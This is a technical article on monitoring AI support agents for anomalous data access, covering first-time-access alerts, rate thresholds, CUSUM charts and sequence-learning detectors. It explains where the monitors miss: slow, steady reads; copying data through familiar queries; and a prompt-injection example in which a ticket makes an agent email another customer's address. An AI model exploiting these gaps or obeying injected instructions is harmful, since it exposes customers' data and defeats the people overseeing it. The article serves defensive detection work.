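The upper limit can also be derived directly. Suppose an agent uses a table at random moments, on average λ times every 28 days. The probability that the table appears exactly once in the history is λe^(−λ). The probability that it is absent from the history and then appears in the next 28 days is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). Since 1 − e^(−λ) is never larger than λ, the second probability is never larger than the first. For a table that the agent uses once every 28 days on average, the two probabilities are 37% and 23%.

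The lower figure of nine applies only if the company keeps every pair it has ever seen. With a rolling 28-day window, old pairs expire and raise an alert the next time they occur, which brings the expected number back to 12. The table is accessed λ times on average in 28 days, and each access raises an alert if the table wasn't used in the preceding 28 days. That has probability e^(−λ), so the table produces λe^(−λ) alerts on average. A company with a 28-day window can expect about 2,400 alerts every four weeks indefinitely. With a history of a year or more, the number falls as the list of known pairs fills up.

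All these estimates assume that accesses are independent and that the agent's work stays the same, but real calls cluster. An agent answering a question about a recalled kettle may read the recall table three times in a minute, so the table counts towards n₃ instead of n₁ and the estimate comes out too low. Counting each table once per ticket is safer. Each observation is then a set of tables, and *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) shows that the Good–Toulmin formula is still close to optimal for such data, as long as the future period is no longer than the past one.

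Longer forecasts are unreliable. To predict a year from four weeks of data, the formula multiplies the number of tables that appear three times by 13³, or 2,197, so one table more or less in that count changes the forecast by 2,197 tables. Orlitsky and colleagues found a way to smooth the formula's terms and predict somewhat further ahead, but no formula of this kind can predict a product recall or a new table.

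### Pooling the agents

Most of the 2,400 alerts are about tables that are new to one agent but already used by others. If the company pools the 200 agents into a peer group, it can replace (a, r) with (peer group, r) and alert only when a table is new to the whole group. The pooled 28-day history contains about a million accesses. A table that each agent uses once in several months appears in it dozens of times, so very few tables appear only once. If three do, the company can expect at most about three alerts in the next 28 days instead of 2,400. The payroll read would still raise an alert unless payroll is already in the pooled baseline.

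This is a large reduction, but one agent's payroll read can make the table look normal for the other 199, as in the learning period. Some rules, including Sumo Logic's, add a new value to the baseline as soon as they alert on it. With a pooled baseline, it is better to keep a new table off the list until somebody approves it, and to attach any further reads to the open alert.

Pooling also hides an agent that suddenly reads many rarely used tables. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a ticket, and it makes an agent search the database for anything valuable. The agent reads 15 tables in ten minutes. The pooled rule raises no alert because each table has been read by some other agent this month, even though no single agent has ever behaved like this.

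The solution is to keep the separate baselines as well, but count new pairs instead of alerting on each one. Rapid7's *Legacy Detection Rules* similarly has one rule for an employee who logs in to a new machine and another for an employee who reaches many new machines in a short time. A support agent with 12 new tables in 28 days averages 0.43 a day. If they arrive independently, the probability of five or more in one day is about 0.008%. Across 200 agents, that is roughly one false alert every two months. In practice there would be more, because a recall or a storm brings several agents to the same unfamiliar tables at once.

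### Predicting which first-time accesses are legitimate

Pooling works well for the support company because all 200 agents do the same job. In a company with many kinds of agents and employees, few have exactly the same job, and the peer groups overlap. Such a company can use a model to estimate how likely each first-time access was and suppress alerts on the likely ones.

Derek Lin, chief data scientist at Exabeam, which sells user behaviour analytics software, has described a system that alerts on first-time access. *First-time Access to an Asset* (Lin, 2017) calls the high number of false positives "an open secret" among practitioners, because people move to new projects and new database servers replace old ones. The paper's remedy is a method that online shops and film services use to predict whether a customer will like a film they haven't seen, based on the ratings of customers with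 similar tastes. Lin applies it to employees and servers, predicting whether an employee would use a server from the behaviour of employees with similar access histories.

Lin and Exabeam used a factorization machine, which calculates a score from a list of facts about the access:

ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Each x is one fact, such as the user's name, the user's department or the server's name. The weights w represent how much each fact matters by itself, so a server that everybody uses gets a higher score. The last term covers pairs of facts. Each fact has a short list of numbers, v, and the product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is large when two facts tend to go together. The model learns an accountant's numbers from the servers the accountant already uses, and the tax server's numbers from its existing users, so it can score the accountant's first visit to the tax server without any record of that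 pair.

Training the model requires examples of illegitimate access, which companies rarely have. Exabeam's patent for the method, *Behavior analytics system for determining the cybersecurity risk*, describes how to make them up. The system finds machines that only one of two groups, such as engineers and personnel staff, has used. It then randomly pairs members of each group with machines used only by the other group, and gives each pair a target of 0. In one version, a user-machine pair with a single access in 30 days gets a target of 1, and a pair with two or more gets 2.

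Lin (2022), in *Sharpening First-Time Access Alerts for Insider Threat Detection*, summarises a test that first appeared at a workshop in November 2017. It covered alerts on four types of entity:

| What the user accessed for the first time | Legitimate alerts suppressed | Malicious cases still detected |
|---|---|---|
| A machine, through a standard Windows log-in protocol | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
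| A machine, for shared files or a printer | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| A zone of the network | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| A program on a computer | About 50% | About 90% |

Lin suggests the result for programs is worse because attackers and ordinary users run many of the same ones. Defining peers by security group and department together gave the best predictions. The researchers left out users with very little history, so those users' alerts did not change.

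The researchers created synthetic malicious cases, for example by pairing users with entities that neither the users nor their peers had used before, and assumed that every alert in the real logs was legitimate. The detection figures are hard to interpret because a model that predicts access from peers' habits will give a low score to something no peer has used. An attacker who stole the accountant's password and went straight to the tax server would look like any other accountant, and the system would probably suppress the alert. The 50% figure is more informative because it comes from real alerts, although the data come from a company that sells the product. It is also consistent with the 30% to 50% reduction that Lin reported from real environments earlier in 2017.

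The model would add little for the support company. All 200 agents have the same job and department, so it could hardly do more than estimate how often the whole group uses each table, which the pooled baseline already records. Even if the model halved the 2,400 alerts, 1,200 would remain.

Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020), in *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, worked on the same problem with public data. They used 90 days of log-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, training their model on the first 56 days and testing it on later ones. The test period contained 76,240 distinct pairs of a user and a destination machine, and 11,418 (15%) were new. That is roughly 450 a day, far more than a security team could investigate.

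In their model, each user i and each machine j has 20 hidden non-negative numbers, αᵢ and βⱼ. The probability that the user connects to the machine at least once is

P = 1 − exp(−(αᵢ·βⱼ + φ)),

where φ is a correction for known facts, such as a manager connecting to a machine in a research lab. If the sum in the brackets is 0.7, the probability is about 50% and a new connection is no surprise. If it is 0.01, the probability is 1% and the connection deserves an alert. Most pairs never occur, and the calculation only needs to go through those that did, so it works on large networks.

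The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case (here, a new pair that really appeared) above a random negative one, with 0.5 being chance. For pairs of a user and the machine the user logged in from, AUROC was 0.90 without the known facts and 0.95 with them. A simple model based on user activity and machine popularity reached only 0.70 for new pairs. Among the known facts, the user's job title and location were especially useful. For new users, whose hidden numbers the model could not have learned, the known facts raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.93. A company with many kinds of agents should therefore record each agent's job and owner as well as its identity.

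A high score here mainly means the model predicts legitimate behaviour well. Sanna Passino and colleagues also had labels from an exercise in which the laboratory's security team attacked its own network, and the model with the known facts ranked the log-ins from that attack better than the standard model did. This is stronger evidence than synthetic cases, but it comes from a single exercise. Wang, Hallgren and Larson (2024), in *A Graph-based Framework for Reducing False Positives in Authentication Alerts*, describe reliable labels for malicious log-ins as extremely scarce, and still consider false positives a prominent problem.

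### Profiles of database queries

Both models score access to machines, but the payroll read took place inside a database. In *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases*, Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007) reduced each SQL query in the audit log to a short description of its command, its tables, the columns it returned and the columns in its conditions. The most detailed version listed every column, while the coarsest recorded only the number of tables and columns.

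They trained a naive Bayes classifier on these descriptions to estimate how likely each role is to send a given query. If a query comes from a support account but most resembles those sent by the personnel department, the system raises an alert. They built one profile for each role because a database has far fewer roles than users, so there are fewer profiles to build and maintain. For databases without roles, they grouped users who send similar queries. They did not profile each user separately because a very active user's profile fits past queries too closely and causes false alarms, while an occasional user's profile is too vague and misses real anomalies.

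The test of the role profiles used 8,368 real queries to a database with 130 tables and 1,201 columns. The queries came from eight applications, which stood in for roles. The anomalies were normal queries with the role label changed. The classifier missed only 2.4% to 2.6% of these, but it flagged 17% to 19% of normal queries. At 17%, the support company's 36,000 daily calls would produce more than 6,000 alerts, compared with 86 from first-time access and separate baselines.

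The comparison is a little unfair because this method can detect more. An agent that often looks up delivery addresses in the customers table might one day ask for dates of birth. The first-time rule would not raise an alert, because the agent has used the table before, even though the column is new to it. The company can get some of this benefit with less work by treating the sensitive columns as separate data sources. The classifier also needs training data from several roles. If it were trained on the 200 support agents alone, it would assign every query to the support role, including the payroll read.

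### Hard cases

A few ordinary events show where the first-time rule breaks down.

An administrator renames the orders table to customer_orders, and the next morning every agent appears to be using a new table. Separate baselines for each agent produce 200 alerts, while a pooled baseline produces one. The company can avoid even that one by tracking the internal number that many databases give each table, which usually stays the same when the name changes. Datadog lists object identifiers among the values its rule can learn. But if the administrator builds a new table and deletes the old one, the number changes even if the name stays the same. The best compromise is to alert only when both the name and the number are new, and to have somebody check the list after any large reorganisation.

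An agent that writes its own SQL can guess at table names. Looking for a phone number, it might try a table called contacts, which doesn't exist, then customer_contacts, which does. The rule should ignore failed queries, because an agent can invent any number of table names and each would be new. A query that fails because the agent has no permission to read an existing table should still trigger its own alert. Microsoft has a separate detection for failed attempts to access unauthorised resources.

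Exploration also produces many real first-time accesses. An agent that lists the database's tables and samples a row from each may be solving a problem sensibly or looking for data to steal, and the first-time accesses look the same either way. For agents that explore, counting the new tables in each session is more useful than alerting on each one. If they explore on every ticket, neither the count nor the alerts help much, and the company would do better to give them a small set of approved queries.

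An agent can also read the wrong data from a table it uses routinely. For example, an agent handling one customer's ticket might read another customer's order. The agent uses the orders table all day, so this combination of agent and table isn't new and raises no alert. The profiles that Kamra and colleagues built would also miss the error, because they describe a query's structure but not the values in it. Treating each customer as a separate data source would raise an alert for nearly all of the 10,000 daily tickets, because most come from customers the agent has never dealt with. This case needs a fixed rule that compares the customer number in the query with the one on the ticket. The rule requires no history, but it works only if the company records both numbers.

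The opposite problem is an alert on a harmless new table. Suppose the marketing department adds a table of current discounts and the agents' instructions tell them to use it. The rule alerts, as designed, but the alert is not useful. The company can approve the table in advance if marketing tells somebody about it. Otherwise, nothing in the pair (a, r) distinguishes the discounts from payroll, where a bad read could do more damage.

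### Weighting by sensitivity

To account for that damage, the company can give each table a sensitivity score and multiply it by how surprising the access is. Exabeam's patent includes both elements. Its system can use the predicted affinity between a user and an entity to weight the risk points for an access instead of suppressing the alert. The prediction also draws on labels such as "critical" and "non-critical".

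A crude version is enough for the support company. Sensitivity could be 1 for ordinary tables and 10 for tables with salaries, bank details or medical information. Surprise could be 1 if the table is new only to this agent and 5 if it is new to the whole peer group.

| Access | Surprise | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the recall table, which other agents have used | 1 | 1 | 1 |
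| An agent reads the new discounts table before anyone else | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| An agent reads the bank details for refunds, which other agents have used | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| An agent reads payroll | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The weights are arbitrary, but their order is reasonable, and an investigator who starts at the top sees payroll first. The weights also make separate baselines practical for the sensitive tables. If six of the 52 less busy tables are sensitive, and agents reach them as often as the others, they account for about 280 of the 2,400 alerts in 28 days, or ten a day. That is manageable, and the separate baselines restore some of what pooling hides, because a second agent that reads payroll would again trigger its own alert.

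Somebody who knows the data can label 60 tables in an afternoon. A large company with 60,000 tables has to rely on software that guesses from column names and sample values, and a wrong label can push a dangerous read to the bottom of the list. Labels also go out of date. For example, a table of delivery notes becomes sensitive when customers start writing door codes in it. If no support ticket requires a table, as with payroll, blocking access to it is better than scoring reads of it.

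Sensitivity weighting still depends on the access being new. The customers table, which holds everyone's names and addresses, is one of the most sensitive in the database, but it is also one of the eight that agents use all day, so a first-time alert will never protect it, however high its sensitivity label. An agent that copies the whole table through familiar queries differs from other agents only in how much it reads. *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, a thesis from Purdue University, points out the same gap in earlier systems, which profiled tables and columns but could not detect growth in the amount of data a query retrieved or changes in how often a user accessed it.

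## Abnormal call rates

A rate alert is meant to catch an agent that copies the customers table using its usual queries. A rate is the number of times one agent performs one operation in one time window, such as a support agent's 20 data calls an hour. The choice of agent, operation and window determines which changes the alert can detect.

The 200 agents together make 4,000 data calls an hour. If one agent triples its calls from 20 to 60, the total rises by only 1%, so the company has to count each agent's calls separately. It also has to track the total, because a faulty instruction that adds three calls an hour to every agent would raise the total by 15% without making any single agent look odd.

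Counting all operations together hides changes in the rare ones. For example, if an agent that normally issues one refund every five hours starts issuing four an hour, its refund rate rises twentyfold, but its total goes from 20 calls an hour to about 24, which is within its normal range.

If an agent normally makes about 20 calls an hour, a burst of 15 calls in one minute raises the hourly count to about 35, which could look like a busy hour. The burst stands out in a one-minute window, where the normal count is 0 or 1. But three extra calls spread over the hour add only one every 20 minutes, so no one-minute window would show them. Fixed windows can also split a burst that runs from 10:55 to 11:05. Overlapping windows avoid this but require more tests.

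Calls should count towards the window in which the agent made them, even if the log entries arrive later in a batch. Epidemiologists face similar delays with laboratory reports. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013) found in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* that weekly counts of many infections varied more when they sorted cases by report date instead of specimen date.

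### Fixed limits and multiples of the average

The simplest rule alerts when the count x exceeds a fixed limit L, say 100 calls an hour. It needs no history, and an attacker can't shift the limit by raising the rate gradually. It works well as a ceiling that no agent should reach. It fails as a measure of normal behaviour when normal call rates differ between agents, tables or hours, because somebody has to choose and maintain a limit for each.

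A multiple of the average adapts by itself. The rule is

alert if x ≥ m × x̄,

where x̄ is the average count in the baseline and m is a chosen multiplier. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests three times the baseline rate for tool calls and five times the session average for tokens, the units of text that a model processes. For workflows that involve several agents, it suggests twice the historical average cost. AWS offers these as starting values for controlling costs and gives no data behind them. An agent can steal a lot of data without tripling its bill.

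For a support agent, three times the average is 60 calls an hour. If an agent reads a table once every five hours on average, the same multiplier sets the limit at 0.6 reads an hour, so every read raises an alert. For the fleet, which averages 4,000 calls an hour, the limit is 12,000, so the agents could make 7,000 extra calls in an hour without raising an alert. A multiplier doesn't account for how much a count normally varies, and small counts vary much more in proportion to their average than large ones.

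### Standard-deviation bands

A band around the average does take variation into account:

alert if x > x̄ + z × s,

where s is the standard deviation of past counts. With z = 3, the usual choice, a normally distributed count exceeds the limit by chance 0.135% of the time. AWS recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three.

The 0.135% is only correct if the company knows the true average and standard deviation. Usually it estimates them from a few past values. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, examine a rule from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that compares today's number of cases with the previous seven days. With seven values and z = 3, the false-alarm probability is 1.55%, more than ten times the expected figure. The correct limit is

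x̄ + t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of past values and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. A company that compares this Tuesday at ten o'clock with the last four Tuesdays has n = 4, and the three-sigma rule then gives false alarms 3.7% of the time.

The three-sigma rule produces even more false alarms when counts are small, because small counts are whole numbers, cannot fall below zero and have a longer tail on the high side. In one example from Allévius and Höhle, the seven past counts are two ones and five twos, and the probability of a false alarm is 9.5%.

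### Poisson and negative binomial limits

A model made for counts avoids some of these errors. If calls occur independently at a constant average rate μ, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution:

P(X = k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. At an average of 20 calls an hour, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5, and the three-sigma upper limit is 33.4, so 34 or more calls in an hour would raise an alert. The probability of that happening by chance is 0.27%, or one hour in 370. This is twice the probability under a normal distribution, because the Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail.

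Support agents don't make independent calls, however. They handle tickets, and each ticket brings a cluster of calls. An agent handles about 5.6 tickets an hour and makes 3.6 calls on each. Suppose that tickets arrive at random and that the number of calls per ticket has a standard deviation of 2.2. The variance of the hourly count is then

5.6 × (3.6² + 2.2²) ≈ 100,

five times the Poisson value.

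The negative binomial distribution has a separate parameter, r, for this extra variation:

P(X = k) = C(k + r − 1, k) × p^r × (1 − p)^k, with r = μ² / (σ² − μ) and p = r / (r + μ).

Here C(k + r − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from k + r − 1, and σ² is the variance. A mean of 20 and a variance of 100 give r = 5 and p = 0.2. The probability of 34 or more calls is now 9.9%, or about one hour in ten.

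The two models have the same average, yet their answers differ by a factor of 37. A count of 34 is 3.1 standard deviations above the average in the Poisson model and only 1.4 in the negative binomial one. An hour with a few more tickets than usual, or two complicated ones, is enough to produce it. The effect on the whole fleet over a nine-hour day is large:

| Alert at | Basis for the limit | False alarms a day if counts are Poisson | False alarms a day if the variance is 100 |
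|---|---|---|---|
| 34 calls an hour | Three standard deviations of 4.5 | 5 | 177 |
| 51 | Three standard deviations of 10 | Almost none | 16 |
| 60 | Three times the average | Almost none | 4 |
| 63 | Negative binomial, probability 0.13% | Almost none | 2 |

Records from working agents suggest that call counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 691,000 sessions of Microsoft's Deep Research agent. The median session had 13 calls to a model, and 1% of sessions had about 160 or more. Under a Poisson distribution with the same median, the top 1% would begin at about 22. These are calls to a model instead of a database, and research questions vary more than parcel queries, so a support company should measure its own variance, though it would be surprising if that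 equalled the mean.

The negative binomial model removes most false alarms by raising the limit, which also makes it miss more real increases. If an agent doubles its rate to 40 calls an hour and its work stays equally bursty, it makes the 63 calls needed to trigger an alert in only about one hour in eight.

### Small, lasting increases

Suppose a hidden instruction makes one agent read three extra customer records an hour, which adds up to 27 a day and about 7,000 in a working year. The best case for the hourly limit is that the counts are Poisson. With an average of 23 calls an hour instead of 20, the agent then reaches 34 calls in 1.9% of hours, so the first alert comes after an average of 53 working hours, or about six working days.

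Each hour on its own is unremarkable, but the hours add up. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + xₙ − μ − k), starting from C₀ = 0, with an alert when Cₙ > h.

Subtracting the allowance k every hour pulls the sum back towards zero while the agent behaves normally. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the increase to be detected, so k is 1.5 here. The exact version for Poisson counts gives almost the same value, 1.46. With k = 1.5, an hour with 27 reads adds 5.5 to the sum, and an hour with 19 subtracts 2.5.

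With the three extra reads each hour, the sum grows by 1.5 an hour on average, so it reaches a limit of h = 18 after about 12 working hours. By then the agent has read about 36 extra records, compared with about 160 under the hourly limit.

A formula by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average time to an alert more carefully:

average time ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / (2κ²), where b = 2κ(h/σ + 1.166).

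For false alarms, κ = k/σ = 1.5/4.47 = 0.335 and b = 3.48, which gives one false alarm per agent every 125 working hours, or 14 days. For detection, κ = (k − 3)/σ = −0.335, which gives a delay of 11 hours, close to the simple estimate. The formula assumes normally distributed counts, but real counts have a long upper tail, so false alarms are somewhat more frequent than calculated.

One false alarm in 14 days is acceptable for one agent, but 200 agents would produce about 14 a day. Raising the CUSUM limit to 35 reduces this to about one a day, and detection then takes 22 hours. The earlier comparison slightly favoured the CUSUM, because the hourly limit gives a false alarm only once in 370 hours. A CUSUM with a limit of 25 has about the same false-alarm interval and detects the extra reads in 16 hours, compared with 53 for the hourly limit.

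A CUSUM detects large jumps more slowly than a limit on single observations. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares a common CUSUM setting with a three-sigma limit. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM takes 38 observations on average to detect the change and the limit takes 155. After a shift of three standard deviations, the CUSUM takes 2.6 and the limit takes 2.0. Practitioners often run both together, according to the chapter.

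An investigator can also use the CUSUM to estimate when the change began. The estimate is the first hour after the sum was last at zero. If somebody corrects the agent's instructions, the sum can restart at h/2 instead of zero, so that it reacts sooner if the correction didn't work. In the chapter's example, this cuts the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4 and shortens the false-alarm interval only from 465 observations to 430.

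These figures depend on the variance. If it is 100 instead of 20, the CUSUM with a limit of 18 gives a false alarm about every 12 hours, so an alert is almost no evidence that the agent has changed. Raising the limit to about 61 restores the 125-hour interval between false alarms, but the CUSUM then takes 29 hours to detect the three extra reads.

Counts that depend on the previous hour's count also cause false alarms. Bourazas describes a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm in 200 observations. If half of each value's deviation from the average carries over to the next value, it gives one in 38. An outage that keeps agents busy all afternoon would cause this kind of carry-over. The standard remedy is to predict each hour's count from the previous ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

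### Counting per ticket

Much of the variation in hourly call counts comes from the number of tickets, which doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. Dividing calls by tickets removes this variation. If a storm raises an agent's load from 50 tickets a day to 80, its data calls rise from 20 an hour to 32, but its calls per ticket stay at 3.6.

The three extra reads come to 0.54 per ticket. A CUSUM that updates after every ticket, with an allowance of 0.27 and a limit of 27, gives a false alarm about every 120 working hours by Siegmund's formula. It detects the extra reads in about 14 hours, compared with 29 for the hourly version on the same bursty data.

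Counting calls per ticket still misses an agent that reads 10,000 customer records in one query. Counting rows returned per ticket would catch it, unless the query returns only a total. The number of distinct customers per ticket is often the most informative count, because most tickets concern one customer. An agent that looks up 30 people to answer a question about one parcel should trigger an alert, even if the lookups are small and spread over an afternoon. A complaint about a delivery to the wrong address, however, may legitimately involve two or three customers.

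The company has to count calls while the ticket is open, since an agent could keep one ticket open all day and an alert sent when the ticket closes would come too late. It also needs separate limits for different kinds of task. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.7 million model requests on a platform for general-purpose agents. User-started and automatic tasks both had a median of two requests, but the 99th percentile was 39 for user-started tasks and 16 for automatic ones. With a shared limit of 39, an automatic task could make more than twice as many requests as its own 99th percentile without triggering an alert.

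Updating per ticket or per call also makes a detector independent of the agent's speed. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 debugging sessions through a score that rose with each error and halved every 150 seconds. With no time between actions, the score crossed its alert limit in every session and stayed above it. With the same errors but 60 seconds or more between actions, it never reached the limit. A CUSUM that updated after each action gave identical results at every speed.

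Modgil's CUSUM raised about 26 alerts per session, in sessions of 25 to 59 actions. Most were repeats, because the sum stayed above its limit after crossing it. It is better to alert once when the sum crosses the limit and not again until it has fallen well below. With this change, Modgil's decaying score never raised more than two alerts in a session. The sample is small, but the same approach applies to any running total.

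### False alarms from many series

Even a rule that is right 99.865% of the time produces many false alarms if the company applies it often enough. Suppose it tracks five counts for each agent: all data calls, rows returned, distinct customers, refunds and address changes. With 200 agents and nine hours, that is 9,000 tests a day. If the counts are normally distributed and the company knows their averages and standard deviations, a three-sigma upper limit gives

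9,000 × 0.00135 ≈ 12 false alarms a day.

The average of 12 false alarms a day doesn't depend on the series being independent. If they are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in any given hour is 74%, but if they rise and fall together, the false alarms come in clusters. If the company estimates each limit from only seven past values, the 1.55% false alarm rate that Allévius and Höhle calculated gives 140 false alarms a day. Even with perfect estimates, values would exceed AWS's two-sigma warning limit by chance about 205 times a day.

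Raising the limit from 3 to 3.7 standard deviations would reduce the number to about one a day, but it would also make real changes harder to detect, as Allévius and Höhle point out for disease outbreaks.

Ranking the alerts is often more practical. The surveillance system that Enki and colleagues studied runs every weekend on a database with 3,303 types of organism, several hundred of which turn up in a typical week. It gives epidemiologists a short list of organisms, ranked by how far each count exceeds the expected count. Enki and colleagues say that the right order arguably matters more than exact error rates. The ranking is right only if scores are comparable between common and rare organisms, and they found that counts for 59% of the organisms they tested varied more than a Poisson model allows.

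A support company could score each count by subtracting its average, then dividing by the difference between the limit and that average. A score of 1 means the count is at the limit and a score of 3 means it is far above, whether the table is busy or quiet. Somebody can then review the ten highest scores each day, however many are above 1. On a day with 11 real problems, though, at least one would go unreviewed.

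Adding the agents' call counts together can replace many weak tests with one strong one. If 200 agents vary independently and each agent's hourly count has a variance of 100, the fleet's hourly total has a standard deviation of 141. The faulty instruction that adds three calls per hour to every agent raises the total by 600, or 4.2 standard deviations, and would probably cause an alert within the hour. A storm that brings in more tickets would also raise the total, so the company should check calls per ticket as well.

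### Daily cycles, loops, batch jobs and drops

On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, weekday requests fell at night to 17.6% of their daytime level. If the support agents worked around the clock and followed the same pattern, they would make 3.5 data calls an hour at night, and a fixed limit of 34 would let an agent work at nine times its usual night rate without triggering an alert. A 24-hour average is also a poor baseline. The agents actually work nine hours a day, so they average 7.5 calls an hour over the full day, and every working hour looks abnormal at almost three times that average.

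The company can compare each hour's call rate with the rate at the same hour in earlier weeks, but four weeks provide only four values per agent. Pooling 200 agents gives 800 values. A regression can instead estimate the effects of the hour and the weekday from the whole history, as epidemiologists do for seasonal diseases. Work that starts automatically needs its own baseline, because Zheng and colleagues found that it was spread much more evenly over the day than other work.

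Retry loops are a common cause of high call rates that doesn't involve an attacker. An agent gets an empty result from a search, treats this as a failure and tries again. The median interval between steps in automatic tool loops on the same platform was 8.3 seconds. At that pace, an agent makes 34 calls in less than five minutes and more than 430 in an hour. The empty results count as successes, so the error rate doesn't change.

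A running count catches the loop in five minutes, while an hourly check could be 55 minutes late. The arguments of the calls help to tell a loop from theft. An agent in a loop usually repeats a query about the same customer, whereas an agent copying data asks about a different customer each time. Developers still need to stop a loop, but they can do it without the security team.

Batch jobs normally make many calls in a short time. The month-end reconciliation of refunds might read 50,000 rows in 20 minutes, and including it in an agent's hourly average would raise the alert limit for the rest of the month, so the job should have its own identity in the log. If the job normally reads five rows per refund and one month reads 50, an alert should fire, even though a large job was expected.

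An unexpected drop in calls can matter as much as a rise. If a search tool starts returning empty results and the agents stop using it, they may answer customers from the ticket text alone. Fewer calls mean less load, so latency and cost improve while the answers get worse. Under the negative binomial model, an hour without data calls has a probability of about 0.03%, so it would occur by chance about once every two days across the fleet. Checking whether the agent closed tickets during that hour distinguishes a broken tool from a quiet spell. The agent may also have found another way to get the data, such as a script that the count doesn't include.

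A second CUSUM can detect smaller drops by adding up shortfalls instead of excesses. Running both directions with the same settings roughly doubles the number of false alarms. Neither direction helps much with rare operations. If an agent normally reads a table once every five hours, the company would have to wait about 35 working hours before the probability of seeing no reads by chance fell to one in a thousand.

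### Rate alerts from AWS and Microsoft

CloudTrail Insights monitors call and error rates for two kinds of event, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail Insights*. Management events concern cloud resources themselves, such as creating a server, and data events concern what those resources hold or do, such as deleting a stored file. AWS added data events to Insights on 20 November 2025 (AWS, 2025). Before that, an agent could have read or deleted an unusual number of files without triggering Insights.

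The extension matters for agents because most of their work consists of data events. Insights counts both reads and writes among data events, according to AWS's pricing examples. The call rate for management events includes only writes, so it doesn't change when an agent lists every server and account in the company's cloud, which an attacker might do before stealing anything.

According to AWS's *Viewing Insights events for trails with the console*, Insights counts calls per minute and records one event when unusual activity starts and another when it ends. Each event shows the average rate before and during the anomaly, with an arrow indicating whether it rose or fell. The earlier average covers roughly the preceding seven days. Another tab lists up to five user identities associated with the unusual activity and with the baseline. After a company turns Insights on, the first events can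 take up to 36 hours to arrive. AWS doesn't state how large a deviation has to be to trigger an event.

The main limitation for the support company is that Insights keeps one baseline per API for a whole account and region. If the agents' 4,000 hourly reads all went through one AWS API, they would average about 67 calls a minute, and an agent that tripled its rate would add less than one call a minute. An agent that copied 1,000 files in a minute would stand out. But if all 200 agents use the same identity, the list of identities wouldn't show which agent did it.

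Microsoft Entra has a rate alert for agents, "sign-in spike", which marks an agent as risky when the agent signs in more often than usual. Microsoft describes this as a possible sign that an attacker is using automation. Like Entra's other agent detections, the alert runs after the event. It counts sign-ins, not data calls, so an agent that signs in once in the morning and then copies the customers table all day would not trigger it. An agent whose connection keeps dropping might sign in 50 times and trigger it without reading anything unusual.

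## Unusual order or content when sources and rates are familiar

Customer 48213 writes to the support company about a late parcel. The ticket also contains an instruction to look up customer 51960 and send that person's details to an outside email address. The agent reads the orders, deliveries and customers tables and sends the email, which includes customer 51960's home address. The session passes the tests for first-time access and call rates because the agent uses all three tables every day, and three data calls and an email are normal for one ticket.

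A rule that compares the customer number in each query with the one on the ticket would catch this. But somebody has to think of such a rule in advance, and it covers one argument of one tool. Detectors that learn from past sessions can look for a wider range of anomalies:

- Order: the agent issues a refund and only then checks whether the parcel arrived. Both calls are ordinary, but in past sessions the check came before the refund.
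- Data flow, which is how a value gets from one call into another: the recipient's address normally comes from the customers table, but here it comes from the text of the ticket.
- Argument content: the query contains another customer's number, and the email contains that customer's home address.

The order of the calls in the example is normal, so a detector that checks only the order would miss it.

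### Learning the usual order

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a system that learns the usual order of calls and the conditions for making them. It needs only the tool names, inputs and outputs in a gateway's log. On the support desk, with a read of each table counted as a separate tool, it would work like this:

1. Give each tool a level, starting from its earliest position in any normal session. If agents look up the customer, then the order, then deliveries or refunds, and send the email last, deliveries and refunds share the third level.
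2. Split each session into chains with one tool per level. A session that reads both deliveries and refunds becomes two chains: customer, order, deliveries, email and customer, order, refunds, email.
3. Have a language model write a rule for each chain that states when the agent follows it.
4. Merge the rules for identical chains. In a clinic, "knee pain" and "arm pain" might both become conditions for a referral to orthopaedics.
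5. Alert if a new session contains an unfamiliar chain. If all its chains are familiar, have the language model check whether the session meets their conditions.

Splitting sessions into chains avoids some false alarms. For example, if an agent reads refunds before deliveries for the first time, the session still splits into the same two chains, so it doesn't trigger an alert.

A single normal session can break the levels, however. If it opens with an email acknowledging the ticket, email moves to the top level. The procedure never ranks an earlier call below a later one, so every tool that agents use before an email moves to the top too, and the order of calls no longer matters. The company could avoid this by recording acknowledgements as a separate tool.

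Liu and colleagues tested the system on two agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that files purchase requests. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. Half of the abnormal sessions had a new sequence of calls, caused by a request outside the agent's job or a malicious instruction in a tool's response. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain sent to psychiatry. The number of abnormal sessions found, out of 150 of each kind, depended on the language model that TraceAegis used:

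| Language model | Clinic, new sequence | Clinic, wrong content | Purchasing, new sequence | Purchasing, wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 143 | 137 | 150 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 142 | 149 | 150 | 130 |
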